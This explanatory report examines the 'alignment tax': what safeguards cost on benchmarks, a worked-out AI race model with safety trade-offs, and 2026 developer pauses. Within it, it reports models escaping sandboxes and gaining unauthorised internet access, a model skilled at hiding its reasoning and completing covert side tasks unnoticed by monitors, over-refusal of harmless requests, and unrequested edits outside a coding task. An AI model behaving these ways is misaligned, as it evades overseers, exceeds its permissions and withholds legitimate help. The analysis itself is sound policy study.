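The safeguards rarely made a difference on ordinary office work. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8 per cent on Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. The safeguards handed some or all of the work to Opus 4.8 in 11 of 324 trials and ended four others, which counted as failures. If Fable 5.1 had succeeded in all four, its score would have been about 1.2 points higher. In a long programming test, Opus 5 took over for at least one turn in 72 per cent of runs, but for under 1 per cent of all turns.

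None of this measures how aligning the model affected its capabilities. Both versions had the same training, and the safeguards limit how people can use the model without changing what it is able to do. Anthropic said that Fable 5, from the previous pair, would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they were the same underlying model. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic uses in some of its tests, which has no safeguards of any kind, would measure the effect of alignment better.

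The comparison gives some idea of the content cost, which the earlier experiments couldn't measure. Anthropic wants to forbid cyberattacks, so even perfect safeguards would cost it some customers. It also admits that the safeguards block some harmless work. They block it less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider margin of safety for a more capable model. Better safeguards could win back customers whose harmless work is blocked, but not those who want to carry out cyberattacks.

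### Can the tax be negative?

Safety training sometimes improves a product. The classic example is InstructGPT, which people preferred to a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Training it to follow people's intentions improved its performance, which is the opposite of an alignment tax.

Anthropic's results suggest that training Fable 5.1 to stay within its instructions would make it safer and also raise its score on FrontierCode, which tests whether a model can fix software without changing anything outside its task. With more time to think, the model solved more of the problems but also began to make small changes nobody had asked for, such as editing a documentation page. These changes count as failures even if they are helpful, so the overall score peaked at a medium level of effort.

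Honesty about uncertainty can likewise raise a model's score, depending on how a test awards points. Suppose a cautious model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. A bolder model gets 75 right and 15 wrong, and declines 10. If only correct answers count, the bolder model scores 5 points higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, both models score 60. With a heavier penalty for mistakes, as in medicine, the cautious model would score higher.

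There is a good objection to counting such gains as evidence that safety involves no tax: developers with no interest in safety will also use any technique that makes a model more capable. Suppose a basic model scores 100, human feedback adds 5 points, and a further measure that only improves safety subtracts 2. The careful developer's model scores 103, which looks like a tax of −3 compared with the basic model. But a careless rival would use human feedback, skip the further measure, and score 105, so the tax relative to that rival is 2.

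The choice of baseline matters more than the sign of the result. OpenAI could reasonably claim a negative alignment tax for the first InstructGPT relative to GPT-3. A company can't claim the same today just because it uses human feedback if its competitors use it too.

A technique that everyone adopts for commercial reasons may still make the world safer. If customers want models that stay within their instructions, even careless developers will train for this, and nobody will fall behind by doing so. But the market rewards only the kinds of safety that customers notice and want, and it may also reward changes that don't make systems safer. A model that follows instructions better is more useful to honest customers and possibly to criminals too.

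Another difficulty is that developers choose which safety methods to use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to adopt a method if it is easy to add and does little harm to capability. Its own method adds synthetic data to the pretraining mix, and it reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. If developers do choose this way, current products will mostly use methods that do little harm to capability. Those products could then lose almost no capability to safety measures, even if the measures that more dangerous systems need would reduce capability substantially.

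### What the scores leave out

Safety work can delay a model's release, a cost that benchmarks don't measure. Huang and colleagues' safety training took minutes, but Anthropic's work on security and alignment delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect the business a model loses by refusing requests. Huang and colleagues include among their examples of harmful questions one that asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. Refusing to answer makes a model look safer and doesn't lower its score on a mathematics test, but someone learning Spanish may have a good reason to ask. An average over many tasks also hides how much more these refusals affect some customers than others. Fable 5.1's safeguards hardly affect an office worker, but a company that tests its clients' computer systems by attacking them may find the model almost useless. Anthropic advises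 such customers to apply for special access to Opus 5 instead.

The most serious gap concerns the model's goals, because most of these studies measure safety by how a model responds to harmful requests, and a model can learn to refuse them without changing much else. Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples were enough to train effective refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the related hypothesis that some safety training changes a model's visible responses more readily than its deeper knowledge and reasoning, though the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that this always happens. If the hypothesis is right, some safety training may reduce performance only slightly, partly because it leaves most of the model's knowledge and reasoning unchanged.

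A developer might also believe that alignment work has succeeded when it hasn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Many questions in alignment have no clear test, so people and AI systems could overlook the same mistakes and become confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can already measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check.

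Checking models may also take more work as they improve. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do would need other methods, and developing them would add to the pointing cost without lowering any benchmark score.

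## When safety does cost something, who wins the race?

A developer can slow down for safety and still finish first. How many precautions it can take depends on how far ahead it is, how badly its rivals want to beat it, and how much each precaution slows it down. A simple mathematical model makes these relationships precise.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is

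score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

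Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.1. B can then win by choosing 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.2. The less capable and less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

The minus sign in the score reflects an assumption that safety slows a team down, which Armstrong and his co-authors built into the model to see what would follow. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, state explicitly that this is an assumption when they restate the model. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes a similar assumption in a different model, where developers that follow safety procedures incur an extra cost and move more slowly. Neither model is evidence that safety is costly. If precautions had no effect on the score, every team would choose total safety, because this would make the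 team more likely to succeed and no less likely to win.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is easiest when every team knows the others' capabilities. D is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, which is 0.2 for teams A and B.

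If A chooses safety level s, B can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning is then worth almost s − D to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − e)s. B has no reason to undercut A as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, A chooses 0.2, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, A can afford 0.4, and at 0.2 it can afford total safety.

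A still wins in all three cases. The most capable team always wins in equilibrium, whatever the teams know about one another, so the model doesn't support the strong claim that aligned systems must lose. Its pessimistic conclusion is that the leader will stay ahead by giving up safety.

A leader that refused to do this could lose. In this two-team example, if A publicly committed itself to total safety and enmity was at its maximum, B would win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. A would get nothing, but the chance of disaster would be about 20 per cent instead of 80, because B would not have to take as much risk to win.

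### Information and extra teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no team's capability, including their own. In the second case, cutting safety by a tiny amount x raises a team's chance of winning by about x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains xse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only makes disaster more likely, for an expected loss of x/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

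The table gives the chosen safety level in each case and the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1. The percentages follow from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | c/(en − e + 1) | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
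| Everyone's | D/e for the winner | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that can see a close rival behind it takes more risks. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so the winner's safety level in this case averages at most μ/(e(n + 1)), which is less than μ/(en).

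Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

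AI companies publish benchmark scores and can test one another's products, so they are probably closer to the last row than the first. Secrecy might move them toward the first row, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also make it harder to build the trust teams need to reach agreements.

People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they only suggest how companies might behave.

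### If safety costs less

The original model fixes the price of safety, since each unit of s always takes one unit off the score. The extension below, which lets the price vary, is this report's own calculation. Let each unit of safety cost k, so that

score = c − ks

To beat a leader at safety level s, the second team now has to choose a level below s − D/k. The same reasoning as before shows that the leader can afford

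s = min(1, D/(ke))

The table shows the result at maximum enmity.

| Cost of each unit of safety, k | Safety level with a lead of 0.2 | Safety level with a lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The leader can be completely safe even when safety has a cost, as long as that cost is small compared with its lead. Until the leader reaches total safety, halving the cost increases its safety as much as doubling the lead or halving the enmity.

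The result changes if the two best teams are exactly tied. D is then 0, and any positive cost reduces safety to zero. The weak claim, that every aligned system carries some alignment tax, has its worst implications for safety in this case. But exact ties are unlikely, and real teams can't measure their positions precisely enough to know they are tied.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine how far ahead a careful developer is (D), how much rivals would mind losing to it (e), or how much training and checking would slow it down (k).

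The extension still describes a single race with a single prize. If the cost of safety compounded, D would shrink as the race went on, so a leader that could be totally safe and still win at the start might not be able to later.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it, fit this model well. According to the EA Forum entry on the tax, developers can pay it individually or as a coordinated group, and researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align.

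Reducing the tax lowers k. The rewritten safety examples did this on a small scale by preserving more of a model's reasoning ability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest something similar for the whole field, by directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. A lower k helps even if developers distrust one another, because each can adopt the better method out of self-interest.

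If researchers can't reduce the tax enough, a leader can absorb some of what remains by giving up part of its lead. Teams can also lower e, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into a joint project. Or they can agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow.

Bova and colleagues work out how one such agreement would affect the race. Under a windfall clause, every firm promises to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. This makes winning less valuable to the winner and losing less painful for the others. If firms pledge a share t of the prize, and regard a donation to those causes as d times as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls to

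e × (1 − t)/(1 − td)

Suppose the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2. Enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. The leader gives away half the prize but is much more likely to win one. Because it also places some value on the donations, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.32. The second team's expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.14.

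These gains depend on firms keeping their promises. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm commits alone. They also acknowledge the harder problem that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would make it pay.

### Does competition eliminate anyone who pays?

Some people think that none of this can work for long, because any developer that makes sacrifices for safety will fall behind one that doesn't, and competition will eventually leave only developers that make none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more cautiously that those who abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety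 concerns.

With so many programmes, at least one will probably be careless, but it wins only if it is close enough to the front for skipping precautions to put it ahead. A team that is 0.5 behind can't catch a completely safe leader by dropping all its precautions if complete safety reduces the leader's lead by only 0.2. The argument also assumes that developers aren't penalised for carelessness, but customers, courts and governments can all penalise them.

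Customers may abandon a developer if they discover that it has ignored safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility in a model with two developers, which share the market in each round in proportion to their speed. With some probability, customers find out that an unsafe developer has skipped its precautions, and it then earns nothing in that round. Suppose skipping them makes a developer twice as fast as its careful rival. It gets two thirds of the market if nobody finds out, so with a probability p of discovery it expects

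⅔ × (1 − p)

If both developers are careful, each gets half the market. Leaving aside the direct expense of precautions, carelessness reduces a developer's expected sales if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. This deterrent is weakest near the end of a race, when a developer might accept losing a round's sales to win the final prize. It also doesn't protect against dangers that customers can't see or don't care about.

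Legal liability works even if customers are indifferent, because it makes the developer pay for harm to other people. For example, if skipping a test saves $50 million but creates a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage, a developer liable for that damage would owe $100 million on average, twice what it saved. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to keep existing civil liability, so that a careless company would still have to pay for the harm even if it had obeyed every AI regulation. But liability deters moderate harms better than the worst ones, because no company can pay out more than it owns and a disaster large enough to destroy the courts would never lead to a judgment.

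Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of safety for developers under the same law. If they must all reach the same safety level, and doing so lowers every score by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. This works even if safety lowers scores a lot, but the regulator has to catch developers that cheat.

The same rule may burden some companies more than others. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, quotes Sacks calling the plan "regulatory capture", but adds that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. If Sacks is right, regulation could help the leading companies stay ahead and make it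 harder for new ones to compete. That would be a reason to scale the requirements to a model's capabilities, but it wouldn't show that careful companies must lose.

Companies could also agree on a common standard without waiting for a new law. This would be one of the most direct ways to keep competition from eroding safety, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may prevent it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this is clearly beneficial. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that the law might also prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

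### What developers gave up in 2026

Leading developers made sacrifices for safety several times in 2026, mostly by accepting delays. This partly tests the claim that nobody in a race can make such sacrifices and stay competitive.

Anthropic held back its model Mythos for about four months, from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said Anthropic had turned away companies under Chinese state control, which would have cost it revenue (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). Amodei's remark about the lead is the closest thing to evidence that rivals gained from a developer's caution, but it is his own estimate, made while defending his company's record.

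Anthropic also loosened its safety policy in February of that year, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company lost no time or revenue by making this change, which is what one would expect of a developer worried about its rivals. Even without the pledge, Anthropic chose to delay its next model later that year.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says that for two weeks it suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

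The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

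Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively. The article doesn't specify how much or which competitor benefited. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead if rivals kept working at full speed and OpenAI made no progress.

OpenAI gave up a product as well as training time. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout to 28 September, 50 days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so OpenAI probably lost several weeks of sales of a better model. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that OpenAI also decided not to go public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November and raised about $81 billion, but this doesn't show that it gained from OpenAI's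 decision, because investors might have given it just as much if both companies had listed.

Anthropic's delay to its next model was the longest planned pause in training, at six weeks or more. Mynavi News reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time but not all of it.

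The faster a company moves, the more progress it loses in each week of delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that speedup applied to the whole company, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in a six-week delay in late 2026 as it would have lost in a 12-week delay a year earlier.

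WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them.

Google is the most obvious candidate for a rival that gained. Freedom Bunker's *“Skynet With A Press Office”: Backlash Erupts After Anthropic Halts Next Model* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases don't show that Google gained from the halt, because Anthropic had not planned to start pretraining its next model until November, so that model couldn't have competed with any of them. Anthropic also decided separately to hold back new frontier models from general release until it got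 better at detecting misuse. That decision could help Google sooner, since it affects what customers can buy.

None of these accounts identifies a customer, a contract or a share of the market that moved to a rival because a developer paused. This is only weak evidence that the pauses did no commercial harm, because companies rarely publish such figures and both developers slowed down in the same year, so neither makes a good comparison for the other. Losses from Anthropic's latest delay might not appear until well into 2027. But these events count against the claim that competition immediately removes any developer that accepts a disadvantage for the sake of safety. OpenAI released a new model within seven weeks of its second pause, and Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record after holding back Mythos for four months.

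### Calls to slow down together

Both companies have asked for rules that would make their rivals slow down too. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which would slow it down far less than the others. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage or the US lead.

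"Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of an open letter, which Amodei's essay cites for its goal. A letter like this can show that people want a slowdown, but it slows a company down only if the company acts on it.

Within hours of Amodei's essay, other leading companies had endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes their new position as putting safety before growth "even at a cost". This is easy to say when each company has to slow down only if the others do too. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Ya Libnan notes that 11 weeks after the essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

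In his second essay, Amodei went further and asked for legislation. He would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The difference in length is what we would expect from the race model, since a company loses less ground by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones.

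Amodei also describes a tension in his strategy of leading by example. A company at the front has more influence on the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. In the model's terms, Anthropic needs a large D to work on safety without falling behind, but trying to increase D may make its rivals move faster.

Even a perfect agreement among American companies might not provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. If China were determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

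Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. If it takes a year or two, better methods and a modest lead might be enough to get most of it done. If it takes many years, no developer has a large enough lead to finish it alone, and the outcome depends mostly on whether governments can reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.
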